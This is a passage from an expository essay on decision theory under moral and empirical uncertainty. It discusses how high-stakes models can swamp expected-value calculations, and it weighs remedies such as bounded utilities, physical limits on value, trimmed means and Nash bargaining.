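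Suppose we can add one person with a well-being of 4 to a population of $n$ people whose average is 10. On the Total View this is an improvement of 4, however large $n$ is. On the Average View it is a loss of $6/(n+1)$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Even if our credence in the Total View is only 0.001 and we count one unit of average well-being as a million units of total well-being, adding the person has the higher expected value once the population exceeds about 1.5 billion.

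This result depends on keeping the exchange rate fixed as the population grows. If we instead matched the two views at the current population each time, the Average View's loss would count as $6n/(n+1)$ units of total well-being, which approaches 6 as $n$ grows. We should then add the person to a large population only if our credence in the Total View is above about 0.6.

Greaves and Ord also apply the argument to human extinction. Suppose that humanity will last another million years on average, with 7 billion people born each century, and that people today can reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if each gives up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being. On the Total View, which counts all 70 trillion future lives, the reduction is worth 700 million lives and the sacrifice is a loss equivalent to 7 million. If only present people count, there is only the loss. Provided that a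 present person's well-being has the same value on both views, the net gain on the Total View is 99 times the loss on the other view, so a credence in the Total View of about 1% is enough to justify the sacrifice.

The ratio is far higher for settling space. Greaves and Ord imagine 100,000 settled planets, each with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life for 200,000 years. If settling them requires a 10% drop in the quality of life on Earth for a century, the gain is a hundred million times the loss. With only ten settlements that each last a thousand years, the ratio falls to about 50, so a credence of about 2% in the Total View would still be enough to favor settlement. Greaves and Ord note that swamping is much harder to produce if we normalize the views statistically, though it can still happen under some methods.

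The dominant view may be a Critical Level view rather than the Total View. On a Critical Level view, adding a person is good only if their well-being exceeds some level $\alpha$. The stakes on these views also grow without limit, and they combine with the Total View into a single view whose critical level is the average, weighted by credence. For example, credences of 40% in the Total View and 10% in a view with critical level $\alpha$ have the same effect as a credence of 50% in a view with critical level $\alpha/5$. If most future lives would fall below the averaged level, the combined view opposes expansion and outweighs the views that favour it.

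The argument doesn't carry over directly to world models. Our credence in the Total View stays the same however many people we imagine, so it always outweighs its rivals if the population is large enough. But a world model may be less probable because it contains more people, so whether large world models outweigh smaller ones depends on how quickly our credence falls as their populations grow.

### Dai's arguments about richer universes

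Wei Dai has made two arguments about universes with far more resources than ours seems to have. The first, from 2014, involves a deal between Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, who cares mostly about her own near future. They think it equally likely that the universe can support about $10^{120}$ computing operations or vastly more. Tom agrees to give Eve his \$1 million if the universe is the smaller one, and Eve agrees to give Tom \$100,000 if it is the larger one. Eve expects to gain \$450,000. Tom also gains in expectation if he thinks a dollar would do more than ten times as much good in the larger universe, but he loses everything he has if the universe is the smaller one.

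Many people are partly like Tom and partly like Eve. Dai asked whether the utilitarian part of such a person should act as if it had made this deal, and so give up its influence over what happens in our universe. If it should, a model with enormous stakes could still affect an agent's choices after the agent had ruled it out. Dai found this conclusion counterintuitive but knew of no specific argument against it. The deal requires two parties who care about size to different degrees, so an agent with a single utility function has no one to trade with. It also assumes that we should honour agreements we never made but would have made before we learned the facts, which is controversial in decision theory.

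The second argument, from Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), is that our universe may also exist as a simulation inside much richer universes, which our descendants might be able to affect, perhaps by persuading whoever runs the simulation to let them out. The expected value of doing so could be much greater than that of filling our own universe with worthwhile lives. Because a mistake anywhere in the reasoning could waste most of the value, Dai recommends becoming better at philosophy before trying this, partly by building AI systems that are good at it.

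One commenter saw no reason why the value of affecting other universes should be orders of magnitude greater, and suspected a two-envelopes error. Suppose we give a credence of 0.9 to the view that a richer universe matters 1,000 times as much as ours, and 0.1 to the view that the two matter equally. If we fix the value of our universe at 1, the richer one is worth about 900. If we instead fix the richer one's value at 1, ours is worth about 0.1, so the richer one is worth about ten times as much. This second ratio can't exceed ten, even if we replace 1,000 with a much larger number. The commenter expected the ratio to shrink towards one as we include more ways of weighting universes.

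Dai replied that each way of weighting universes should count in proportion to its plausibility, and proposed a test in which our universe can support either $10^{120}$ or $10^{10^{120}}$ operations. Dai thought that more than 80% of the parts of a person that care about unused resources would consider the larger universe at least 100 times as valuable. The commenter put the share at 50% or 60%, and added that other universes are much harder to influence.

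The commenter's objection is strong if the agent is unsure how to value universes of different sizes, but it doesn't work if the agent values every life equally and is unsure only how many lives there are.

### Lotteries that are better than themselves

Such an agent, like a total utilitarian, has unbounded utility. Christiano proved that preferences of this kind conflict with very weak conditions on choices between lotteries. The proof doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive. It shows that no preferences over all possible lotteries can meet three conditions:

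- Antisymmetry: no two lotteries are each better than the other.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before.
- Dominance: replacing every prize in a lottery with something better makes the lottery better.

To see the conflict, take a lottery with prizes worth 0, 1, 3, 9 and so on, and replace each prize with a coin toss:

| Original prize | Probability | Replacement |
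|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | Coin toss between 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | Coin toss between 0 and 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | Coin toss between 0 and 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | Coin toss between 0 and 27 |

Every replacement is an improvement. For example, an even chance of 3 is worth 1.5, which is more than the 1 it replaces. But the probabilities stay the same. Half of the coin tosses give 0, so the chance of 0 is still 1/2. The chance of 1 is half of 1/2, or 1/4, and the chance of 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8. The new lottery is the same as the old one, so Dominance implies that the lottery is better than itself.

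The conflict is worse if outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Take prizes worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we group the prizes in pairs, starting with 1 and −3, every pair has a negative expected value. If we instead set aside the first prize, which is positive, and pair the rest starting with −3 and 9, every pair has a positive expected value. The lottery is therefore both a mixture of gambles that are all worse than nothing and a mixture of gambles that are all better than nothing. This violates the principle that a mixture of gambles all better than some outcome should itself be better than that outcome, and Christiano finds it hard to think of a more basic principle.

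Several commenters attributed the problem to the probabilities. One was comfortable with unbounded utilities as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough, the same condition applied to the series of models above. Others suggested that an agent's credences needn't include every infinite mixture, so the agent might never face a lottery like this.

Christiano replied that we already seem to face one when we think about the number of happy people. There might be a 5% chance that a civilization could last extremely long by computing while producing almost no entropy, which would multiply the number of happy lives by more than $10^{100}$. There might be a 1% chance that resources gathered early would grow exponentially and support even more lives, in which case we should hurry to settle space. There might be a 20% chance that the universe is vastly larger than the part we can reach and contains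 many civilizations like ours, in which case avoiding extinction matters more than speed. Each possibility seems to outweigh everything smaller, and combining them gives still larger universes. He concluded that we can justify almost any priority this way, depending on how we match up the possibilities.

Another participant wasn't convinced that the series goes on forever, arguing that regions we can't reach shouldn't affect our choices and that physics may limit the rest, since errors accumulate in any very long computation. This participant accepted enormous but finite differences in value and was willing to act on them. The argument about unreachable regions is less convincing if many people elsewhere face the same choice as we do and tend to decide alike. Christiano made the related point that in a universe big enough for one decision to affect an enormous number of people, a similar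 number could be making ordinary decisions like ours. The stakes of ordinary decisions would then be enormous too, and the best behaviour might be much the same under the vast model as under a small one.

### Amplified theories and copied worlds

On the universal scale that MacAskill and colleagues propose, one theory can be an amplified version of another, with larger stakes even though it describes nothing larger. Suppose the exchange rate in the four-policy example is 1/100 and the agent has a credence of 0.9 in the small model. B's advantage then contributes 9 and D's 0.8, so the agent should choose B. If the agent moves a credence of 0.0001 from the large model to a version amplified a million times, that version alone contributes 800 in favour of D.

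Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to have very low credence in such "hysterical" versions, but Baker doubts that we can rule them all out. A theory and its amplified version recommend the same acts for the same reasons, and neither is simpler, so we can choose between them only by intuition. Any cutoff would also be hard to defend, because someone who rejects a version amplified $k$ times as too extreme would probably have rejected one amplified very slightly less. Since there is no largest version, credence must not only be low in each version but also fall faster than the amplification rises.

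A world model can have a distinct amplified copy only if its utilities measure something beyond the agent's preferences. Otherwise, amplifying them just changes the unit, so there is no further hypothesis to give credence to.

If utility measures a real quantity, such as the number of happy people, an amplified version of a model has to contain more of that quantity. For example, it could describe a universe made of a million identical copies of the original world. People in each copy would see exactly what people in the original world see, so no observation could distinguish the two models. If the people in every copy make the same choices, an agent that counts them all would rank its policies in the same order in both models, but the stakes would be a million times larger in the amplified one. An agent that doesn't value exact duplicates would see no difference in stakes.

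Baker's argument is therefore weaker for world models. The copied universe contains more things than the original, so an agent that prefers models with fewer things has a reason to consider it less likely. But "a million copies of this" adds little to a description's length, so a prior based on description length would make the copied universe only slightly less likely.

### Infinite stakes

If a policy has infinite utility in some model, its expected utility is infinite at any credence above zero. A one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite gain then has the same expected utility as a 99% chance. If the policy also has infinitely negative utility in another model, its expected utility is

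$$p \cdot \infty - q \cdot \infty,$$

which is undefined for any positive $p$ and $q$. Baker points out that many people should give some credence to both possibilities for every option, in which case maximizing expected value gives them no advice at all. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, keeps this problem apart from swamping. With infinite values the calculation breaks down, but with large finite values it works and gives advice that seems wrong.

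An infinite universe makes acts hard to compare even if the agent can affect only a finite part of it. Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* considers a world that already contains infinite pleasure and pain. Ending world hunger would leave both totals infinite, and so would causing a famine. A utilitarian who judges acts by the totals has to treat the two acts as equivalent.

Surreal numbers, which Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio proposed using, can solve part of the problem. They include an infinite number $\omega$ with $\omega - \omega = 0$ and half of $\omega$ smaller than $\omega$, so an agent could prefer a 99% chance of $\omega$ to a one-in-a-billion chance of it. But a billionth of $\omega$ is still larger than every finite number, so, as Baker notes, a theory with infinite stakes would outweigh all the theories with finite ones.

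### Should the larger stakes count?

We already base decisions on unlikely dangers when the stakes are high enough. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. MacAskill and colleagues note that, until physicists had done the calculations, this hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. Nobody would have concluded that the destruction of the planet must be less bad than it seemed. MacAskill and colleagues think the same holds for moral theories, and that any problem with tiny probabilities is a problem for decision theory in general. Their argument applies even better to world models, because these are empirical hypotheses like Teller's.

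Ignoring stakes also has odd results. Baker imagines someone who gives equal credence to Peter Singer's view that we have demanding duties to people in poverty and to Dudeism, a religion based on a film character, whose teaching is to take it easy. It seems clear that this person should spend more on charity than on bowling. Makins regards this sensitivity to stakes and the problem of swamping as two aspects of the same thing.

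Greaves and Ord suggest judging each case by how low the credence is and how repugnant the advice is. Most people think it rational to insure a house even if the chance of making a claim is well under 1%. It seems irrational to give your wallet to an unarmed stranger who promises any finite reward you name, even though you can't be certain the promise is false. In the extinction example, a credence of about 1% in the Total View is enough for that view to determine the advice, and the advice is hardly repugnant, so Greaves and Ord compare the case to insurance.

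They are less comfortable with another result. At any positive credence in the Total View, every population of very happy people has lower expected moral value than some much larger population with lives barely above the averaged critical level. They think this is closer to the stranger's offer and may be a good reason to change how we treat tiny probabilities, though not to give up expected value in ordinary cases.

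In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk defends a limited form of fanaticism, with an argument that covers only rescue cases. Fanaticism is the view that, for any finite good and any positive probability, there is a finite good so large that having it with that probability is better than having the first good for sure. Kowalczyk suggests that our reluctance to accept fanatical conclusions may often be warranted even if fanaticism is true.

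Fully accepting the result would considerably change people's lives. Baker thinks that finding the most plausible high-stakes theory would become a top research priority, leading from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. We would then have to live by whichever theory of infinite stakes seemed most plausible, or else constantly act against our own judgement.

An agent that accepts swamping in principle also has to know its credences accurately enough to apply it. On the raw numbers in the four-policy example, it only has to judge whether its credence in the large model is above about 1.2%. With stakes of $10^{10}$ and $10^{50}$, it should follow the large model if its credence in that model is $10^{-39}$, and the small model if that credence is $10^{-41}$. It's hard to see how an agent could use evidence or reflection to work out which of those two numbers is closer to its credence.

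## Limiting how much a high-stakes model can count

An agent that can't tell whether its credence in a model is $10^{-39}$ or $10^{-41}$ might want a rule that keeps enormous stakes from determining its choices. One option is a bounded utility function, whose values stay within fixed limits. Bounding compresses large utilities more than small ones. This preserves the order of sure outcomes but changes the agent's attitude to risk, whereas rescaling leaves its ranking of gambles within each model unchanged.

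### What a bound does to two models

A simple bounded function for outcomes worth zero or more is

$$u(x) = \frac{x}{x+c},$$

which approaches 1 as $x$ grows and reaches one half when $x = c$. We'll start with $c = 100$.

Suppose policy X gains 10 if the small model is true, policy Y gains $10^9$ if the large model is true, and each gains nothing otherwise. Both models measure utility in the same unit, and the agent assigns credence 0.999 to the small one.

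| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | $0.999 \times 10 \approx 10$ | $0.001 \times 10^9 = 10^6$ |
| Bounded, $c = 100$ | $0.999 \times \tfrac{10}{110} \approx 0.091$ | $0.001 \times \tfrac{10^9}{10^9+100} \approx 0.001$ |

With the bound, the agent chooses according to the small model instead of the large one. Raising the large model's stakes makes no difference, because Y's total can't exceed 0.001. The agent now follows the large model only if its credence in that model is above about 1/12.

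The bound also applies when the agent is certain of the large model. A sure gain of 1,000 has a bounded utility of $1000/1100 \approx 0.91$, while an even chance of $10^9$ has an expected bounded utility of about 0.5. The agent therefore takes the 1,000, although the gamble has an expected value of 500 million before bounding. It would also prefer a sure 101 to an even chance of any amount, however large.

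A larger $c$ makes the agent bolder within the large model, but it also gives that model more influence:

| $c$ | X | Y | Sure gain as good as an even chance of $10^9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.001 | about 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.000998 | 0.001000 | about 10,000 |
| $10^8$ | 0.0000001 | 0.00091 | about 83 million |

The two policies tie when $c$ is about 9,980. At any lower value, the agent prefers a sure 10,000 to an even chance of a billion. At any higher value, the large model determines the agent's choice despite its credence of 0.001. The agent can't be cautious about unlikely models while taking risks on gambles within them, because the calculation treats a credence in a model like any other probability.

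It could separate the two by bounding each model's expected utility for a whole policy instead of the utility of each outcome. This would preserve each model's ranking of policies. But like the agent who averaged square roots, the agent would sometimes prefer tossing a coin between two policies to choosing either one, which violates Independence.

A lower limit on utility has the drawback that it can lead an agent to risk a huge loss to avoid a much smaller one. Baker uses the function $100\tanh(x/100)$, which stays between −100 and 100. An agent with this utility function would rather face a 90% chance of losing $10^9$ than a sure loss of 1,000, since the gamble has an expected utility of −90 and the sure loss has a utility of almost exactly −100.

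### The unit and the zero come back

The constant $c$ is in units of utility, so a bound doesn't remove the problem of scale. Multiplying a model's utilities by $k$ has the same effect as dividing $c$ by $k$. If the two models have no common unit, the agent has to choose a $c$ for each, and these choices determine its attitude to risk within each model as well as the trade-off between the models.

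The four-policy example shows how odd the results can be. Assume each policy leads to a certain outcome in each model, and bound all utilities with $c = 100$. As before, B is better in the small model and D in the large one.

| Large model's utilities | B beats D above a credence of, unbounded | Bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by 100 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Raw numbers | 0.988 | 0.815 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 0.9999 | 0.088 |

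Multiplying the large model's utilities always gives it more influence when there is no bound. A bound makes that influence eventually fall again as the multiplier grows, because B and D both approach the limit and the difference between them almost vanishes.

The choice also depends on where zero is set. Suppose both models contain value the agent can't affect, such as the happiness of people who lived long ago, and the agent bounds the total. If this background value is above about 9,880 units, Y beats X again, even with $c = 100$. Adding 10 to a large total barely changes the bounded utility, while adding $10^9$ still covers most of the remaining distance to the limit. The agent would therefore need to know about ancient history to decide which model to follow. It could bound only the gains it causes, but then it needs a baseline for measuring them.

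### Baker's case against bounds and caution

Baker's objections concern agents who are uncertain about morality. Bounding works only if every theory the agent takes seriously is bounded, and total utilitarianism isn't. Baker quotes Bradley Monton's argument that one can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that each added orphan matters as much as the others. A version of utilitarianism in which extra lives count for less and less is a rival theory, so an agent who adopts it still faces unlimited stakes if they keep some credence in the original.

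One might reply that unbounded theories can be ruled out, because rational people must have bounded utility functions and a moral theory is just a claim about which utility function to adopt. Baker doubts that rational people must have bounded utility functions, because it seems reasonable to value each extra happy day as much as the last and to be neutral about risk in gaining them. Anyone who even suspects that this is reasonable can't rule out unbounded theories.

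Another approach, used in Baker's tanh function, is to leave the theories unbounded and be cautious when combining them. The function corrects the case in which a fanatical theory with a credence of 0.00001 assigned one option a value of 1,000,000. The moderate theory's top-ranked option now scores 9.97 and the fanatical theory's about 5. But the function also hides differences that should count. Baker describes an agent with a credence of 0.49 in a theory that puts one option ahead by 100,000, and 0.51 in a theory that puts the other ahead by 10,000. The first option seems clearly better, with an expected value of 49,000 against 5,100. After bounding, both gaps are about 100, so the second option wins by 51 to 49.

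A person who is uncertain about morality should also be uncertain whether such caution is right. Baker shows that this uncertainty can make the fanatical theory decisive again. If the theory's stakes rise from 1,000,000 to $10^9$, the option it ranks highest leads by about 10,000 under the unbounded rule and trails by about 5 under the bounded one. An agent that averaged the two rules' scores, weighted by its credence in each, would follow the fanatical theory if its credence in the unbounded rule was above about 0.0005. Nobody has established that one should average rules, and doing so assumes that their scores share a unit. Baker concludes only that someone who ignores the unbounded rule needs an argument for ignoring it.

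Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory represents caution by changing the weights on probabilities and leaving utilities unchanged. One of her examples squares each probability of a gain. This gives X a value of about 10 and Y a value of $0.001^2 \times 10^9 = 1000$, so the large model still determines the choice. Large enough stakes can overcome any weight above zero. If the agent instead gives small probabilities no weight, it has to treat a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom as a free penny. Baker also cites arguments that such agents violate dominance, have cyclic preferences or accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

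### Leaving out what we know to be false

Some decision theorists think we may ignore possibilities that we know to be false, even if our credence in them isn't quite zero. On this view, we can keep our wallet when a stranger promises astronomical rewards for it, because we know the stranger is lying. Baker accepts this for the sake of argument, but denies that we know every high-stakes moral theory to be false. Absolute prohibitions have serious defenders, and total utilitarianism may imply that our effects on the far future matter more than almost anything else.

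This strategy should work better for world models. Baker notes that outlandish factual hypotheses usually explain the evidence worse than their ordinary rivals, which isn't true of amplified moral theories. An agent could often know that a model invented to justify a huge reward is false. But some large models are normal scientific hypotheses that nobody knows to be false, such as a universe far bigger than the part we can see. The agent in the example also can't claim to know that a model is false just because it gives the model a credence of 0.001, since by that standard it would ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance that its house will burn down.

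### Normalization and real differences in stakes

Normalizing prevents swamping, but Baker thinks its drawbacks are too serious. Suppose the person with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding ethics and in Dudeism has to choose between an evening of charity work and an evening of bowling. Singer's view puts charity ahead by 1,000, and Dudeism puts bowling ahead by 1. Normalizing over these two options makes the gaps equal, so raising the credence in Dudeism to 0.51 is enough for the person to go bowling.

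Switching from narrow to broad normalization doesn't help much, because a broad method would still scale up Dudeism, under which little matters, until its typical stakes matched those of Singer's view.

A better reply is that MacAskill and colleagues propose normalizing only theories that have no common scale. The example is persuasive because Singer's view obviously has higher stakes, but if we know that, the two theories are comparable and we shouldn't normalize them. This answers the objection, though it also means normalization can't prevent swamping between models that already share a unit.

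### Whose utilities are they?

Makins argues that the trouble starts when we take the numbers from the moral theories themselves. Decision theory is about the best way to pursue one's own aims, so we should use the strength of the agent's desires on the supposition that each theory is true. The agent then maximizes

$$\sum_j P(T_j)\,d(A \mid T_j),$$

where $d(A \mid T_j)$ is how much the agent would want option $A$ if theory $T_j$ were true.

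In Makins's example, a lottery winner is choosing between giving to a malaria charity and giving to close relatives. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, which assigns the charity a value of 1,000 and the relatives 10. They have a credence of 0.6 in a theory that emphasizes family, which assigns the charity 40 and the relatives 60. Expected choice-worthiness favours the charity by 424 to 40. But the winner's desires might not be as strong as the values in the impartial theory. Suppose that if the impartial theory were true, the strength of their desire would be 50 for giving to the charity and 30 for giving to the relatives, while their desires under the family theory would match its values. Weighting these desires by the same credences favours the relatives by 48 to 44.

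High stakes can still affect this person's desires, but not necessarily in proportion. Swamping occurs only if someone actually has extreme desires, and Makins sees nothing wrong with it then. One objection is that judging something to be right necessarily motivates us. Makins replies that such a judgment might always motivate us somewhat, without necessarily motivating us in proportion to the value the theory assigns. Someone who cared too little could be open to moral criticism without being irrational about how to get what they want.

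Makins's proposal makes less difference for world models, because the utilities in each model were already the agent's own. It helps with Baker's first objection, though. If a utility function only represents what the agent wants, there is no true unbounded theory for the function to get wrong, so the agent can simply have bounded preferences. But the agent must then be willing to take a sure 1,000 over an even chance of $10^9$. An agent that cares about each extra person as much as the last isn't willing to do that, and adopting the bound just to escape swamping would misrepresent what it wants. An agent that is unsure of its own utility function still faces Baker's objection if any candidate is unbounded.

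### Bounds drawn from physics

A limit could also come from physics. Sandberg and Manheim argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021) that if current physics is broadly right, our decisions can create only a finite amount of value. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so we can never reach anything that is now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away. Matter decays and black holes evaporate, which limits the time available. Physics also limits how much information a region can hold, to about $8.3 \times 10^{121}$ bits for the reachable universe.

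These limits can rule out some high-stakes models. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 100,000 years, it would become $10^{860}$ times larger. But we can't travel faster than light, so in that time we could reach only our galaxy and its surroundings, and the space we can reach grows only with the cube of time. Sandberg and Manheim imagine turning the galaxy's entire mass into people who each produce $10^{100}$ dollars' worth of value a year. Even this corresponds to an annual return of only about 0.3% on everything humanity could invest today.

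They extend the argument to people who consider one good infinitely better than another. If the universe has room for at most $M$ units of each good, large finite numbers can represent such a ranking. For three goods, with A above B and B above C, their formula is

$$U = N_C + (M+1)N_B + (M^2+1)N_A,$$

where $N_A$, $N_B$ and $N_C$ are the amounts. The last weight is slightly too small. With $M = 2$, one unit of A is worth 5 but two units of B are worth 6. A weight of $(M+1)^2$ fixes this, so an absolute priority doesn't require infinite utility as long as outcomes are certain.

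But the physical limit is far too high to protect an agent from swamping. Suppose value can't exceed one unit per bit. An agent with 10 units at stake in its small model would still have to follow a model in which the whole capacity of the reachable universe was at stake, unless its credence in that model was below about $10^{-121}$. And physics doesn't imply that value is proportional to bits. A memory of $n$ bits can be in $2^n$ states, so if each state could be better than the last by a fixed amount, the maximum would be around $2^{8.3 \times 10^{121}}$. The agent has to decide how value depends on physical quantities before it can convert a physical limit into a limit on utility.

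Sandberg and Manheim also propose ignoring probabilities so small that no possible evidence could convince us that the event had happened. Their generous estimate of this limit is odds of about $e^{10^{123}}$ to 1 against, based on the number of quantum states of the visible universe. This cutoff is much too low to exclude a model with a credence of $10^{-40}$. It's also unclear why an agent should ignore outcomes it could never confirm, since people reasonably care about what happens after they die.

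The larger difficulty is that the argument assumes a single universe with the physics we know, and an agent with rival world models may be unsure of that assumption. If the expansion weren't accelerating, for example, settlement could continue indefinitely and reach ever more matter. Sandberg and Manheim consider such alternatives unlikely, because scientists have tended to discover new limits and because several independent parts of current physics would have to be wrong. These are good reasons for a low credence, but Sandberg and Manheim concede that any probability of being wrong brings back an infinite expected value. Even if every model has its own physical limit, there may be no single limit that holds across all of them.

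### Trimming the extremes

Another approach changes only how the agent combines the utilities. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) gave what they believed was the first formal definition of fanaticism. They treated moral theories as voters and credences as the weights of their votes.

They call a group of theories dominant if removing all the other theories leaves the overall ranking of options unchanged, and those other theories give a different ranking on their own. A group with little credence can be dominant without this being a problem, for example when a theory with a credence of 0.01 breaks a tie. So they call a rule $k$-fanatical only if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add a dominant group with a total credence of at most $k$. A rule that is $k$-fanatical for every $k$ between 0 and 0.5 is "Pascalian".

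They prove that maximizing expected choice-worthiness is Pascalian. So is maximin, which picks the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest. Their example is a firefighting robot with time to enter only one of two rooms. One theory, with a credence of 0.99, scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. The other, with a credence of 0.01, scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are about −101 and −12, so a robot that maximizes expected choice-worthiness enters the right room, even though the theory it almost fully accepts ranks the left room higher.

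Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. The trimmed mean removes each option's most extreme scores, up to a total credence of $k$ at each end, and averages the rest. It is fanatical at any level above $k$, but not at $k$ or below. The weighted median uses only the middle score and isn't fanatical at any level below 0.5. Under either the median or a trimmed mean with $k = 0.1$, the robot ignores the second theory and goes left.

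With $k = 0.01$, the trimmed mean also selects X over Y in the earlier example. It can give a finite average even for an endless series of models with growing stakes. If model $n$ has a credence of $1/2^n$ and stakes of $10^n$, the rule removes every model after the seventh and leaves an average of about 98,000, whereas the total without trimming is infinite.

But the cutoff is abrupt. A model with stakes of $10^9$ has no influence at a credence of 0.01 and contributes about $10^7$ at a credence just above that. The rule can also keep a model whose credence is below $k$. If two large models favour Y and each has a credence of 0.006, their total exceeds 0.01, so the rule removes only the one with the higher score, and the other still far outweighs the small model.

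Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that once one theory has a credence above 0.5, the median ignores all the others, however high their stakes are. They suggest that a moderate amount of trimming is probably the best compromise between sensitivity to stakes and sensitivity to credences.

Both rules also need the models' utilities to share a zero, whereas expected utility needs only a shared unit. Suppose three equally likely models value one policy at 1, 5 and 9 and another at 2, 4 and 10. The medians are 5 and 4, so the agent chooses the first policy, although two of the three models favour the second. If we add 10 to both of the first model's values, the medians become 9 and 10 and the choice reverses. Szabo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that theories share both a zero and a unit, but rival world models may share neither.

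Passing their test also doesn't rule out swamping. Bounded expected utility isn't $k$-fanatical for any $k$ below 0.5, because an existing theory can have a gap so close to the maximum that no less likely theory could outweigh it. This is true even with $c = 10^8$, where the model with a credence of 0.001 determined the choice between X and Y.

### Adjusting credences for each option

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil 2026), a later paper from the same group, keeps expected choice-worthiness as the standard rule and adjusts the credences. Szabo and Modgil argue that a theory should count for less where the agent can't apply it reliably. For instance, a robot with little time to calculate should put less weight on a theory that depends on predicting distant consequences. They let a theory's credence differ between options because it may be reliable about one and not another.

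This can lead the robot to reject an option that every theory prefers. In Szabo and Modgil's example, one theory scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and the other scores them 4 and 3. The adjusted credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The expected scores are 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They don't think it is necessarily a fault.

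An agent that doubts a high-stakes world model's estimate for one policy should lower that estimate and keep the same credence in the model for every policy. Suppose that in the four-policy example, the agent finds the large model's value of 900 for D suspicious, so it uses a credence of 0.05 in that model when evaluating D but 0.5 when evaluating C. C would then be worth 50 and D 45, so the agent would prefer C, although D is just as good in the small model and far better in the large one. If the agent instead lowered the 900 and used one credence for both policies, it would still prefer D unless the corrected estimate fell below 100.

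## Deciding without a common scale

Methods that bound or trim utilities still combine numbers from different models, so those numbers need a common unit. Some decision rules don't need one. They use the agent's credences and each model's own utilities, and replace the exchange rate between models with something else, such as a fallback outcome or a share of the agent's resources. Most of these rules treat moral theories as if they were people who disagree and have to compromise.

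### Nash's solution for two models

In a bargaining problem, two or more people can all gain by cooperating, but they favour different agreements. The disagreement point is what each of them gets if they don't agree. In 1950, John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over this point. It is the only solution that meets four conditions:

- Rescaling one person's utilities changes nothing.
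- No alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- People in identical positions get the same utility.
- Removing an option that the bargainers wouldn't have chosen changes nothing.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, put moral theories in place of the people and use credences as exponents. With a credence of $p$ in the first of two world models, the agent chooses the policy or lottery $x$ that maximizes

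$$(V_1(x)-d_1)^{p}\,(V_2(x)-d_2)^{1-p},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the utilities of the disagreement point. It considers only options that are at least as good as this point in both models.

To see that scale doesn't matter, replace $V_2$ with $kV_2 + c$ for any positive $k$. The disagreement utility becomes $kd_2 + c$, so the second factor becomes

$$(kV_2 + c - kd_2 - c)^{1-p} = k^{1-p}\,(V_2-d_2)^{1-p}.$$

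Every option's product changes by the same factor $k^{1-p}$, so the best option stays the best.

In the four-policy example, a lottery that gives D with probability $q$ and B otherwise is worth $10(1-q)$ in the small model and $100+800q$ in the large one. We'll use the worse of B and D in each model as the disagreement point, which is 0 in the small model and 100 in the large one. The agent then maximizes $(10(1-q))^p\,(800q)^{1-p}$. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

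$$\frac{p}{1-q} = \frac{1-p}{q}, \quad\text{so}\quad q = 1-p.$$

The agent therefore chooses B with a probability equal to its credence in the small model. Raising D's 900 to a billion doesn't change this probability. A large model with a credence of 0.001 has a 0.1% chance of determining the choice, however high its stakes are.

### Moving the disagreement point

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points for moral theories. One assigns each theory its worst result among all the options, or among only the undominated ones. Another is a lottery that selects each theory's top-ranked option with probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory. A third is set from outside the calculation, such as doing nothing. The table shows how much the choice of disagreement point can matter for B and D.

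| Disagreement point | Small model | Large model | Chance of D at a credence of 0.5 in the small model | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse of B and D in each model | 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Worst of all four policies in each model | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| The same, with the disastrous policy E added | 0 | −9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy D | 0 | 900 | 1 | 1 |
| A disaster in the small model only | −1,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

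Adding E, which the agent should never choose, can rule out D. The agent can prevent this by ignoring dominated policies when it sets the disagreement point. But as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, a normalization can also ignore dominated options, so this isn't an advantage of bargaining.

In the last row, the agent chooses D for certain even at a credence of 0.99 in the small model, because B and D are both so much better than the disaster that the difference between them hardly affects that model's factor. The rule resists large stakes in the sense that multiplying a model's utilities has no effect, but an unlikely model can still determine the choice if the fallback is bad enough in the rival model.

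The agent has replaced one arbitrary choice with another. The choice of fallback may be easier to think about, because a fallback can be an actual policy, such as carrying on as before. But the agent must choose B if carrying on means A, and D if carrying on means D.

The rule's choice also depends on whether the agent can use lotteries. If the agent has to choose B or D outright and uses the worst of all four policies as the disagreement point, D's product is zero because D gains nothing in the small model. The agent then chooses B even if it is 99% sure of the large model.

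### When a model's weight depends on its rival

Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* distinguishes individual normalizations from collective ones. Range and variance normalization are individual because each utility function's scale depends only on that function. In a collective normalization, the scale can also depend on the other functions and on the credences.

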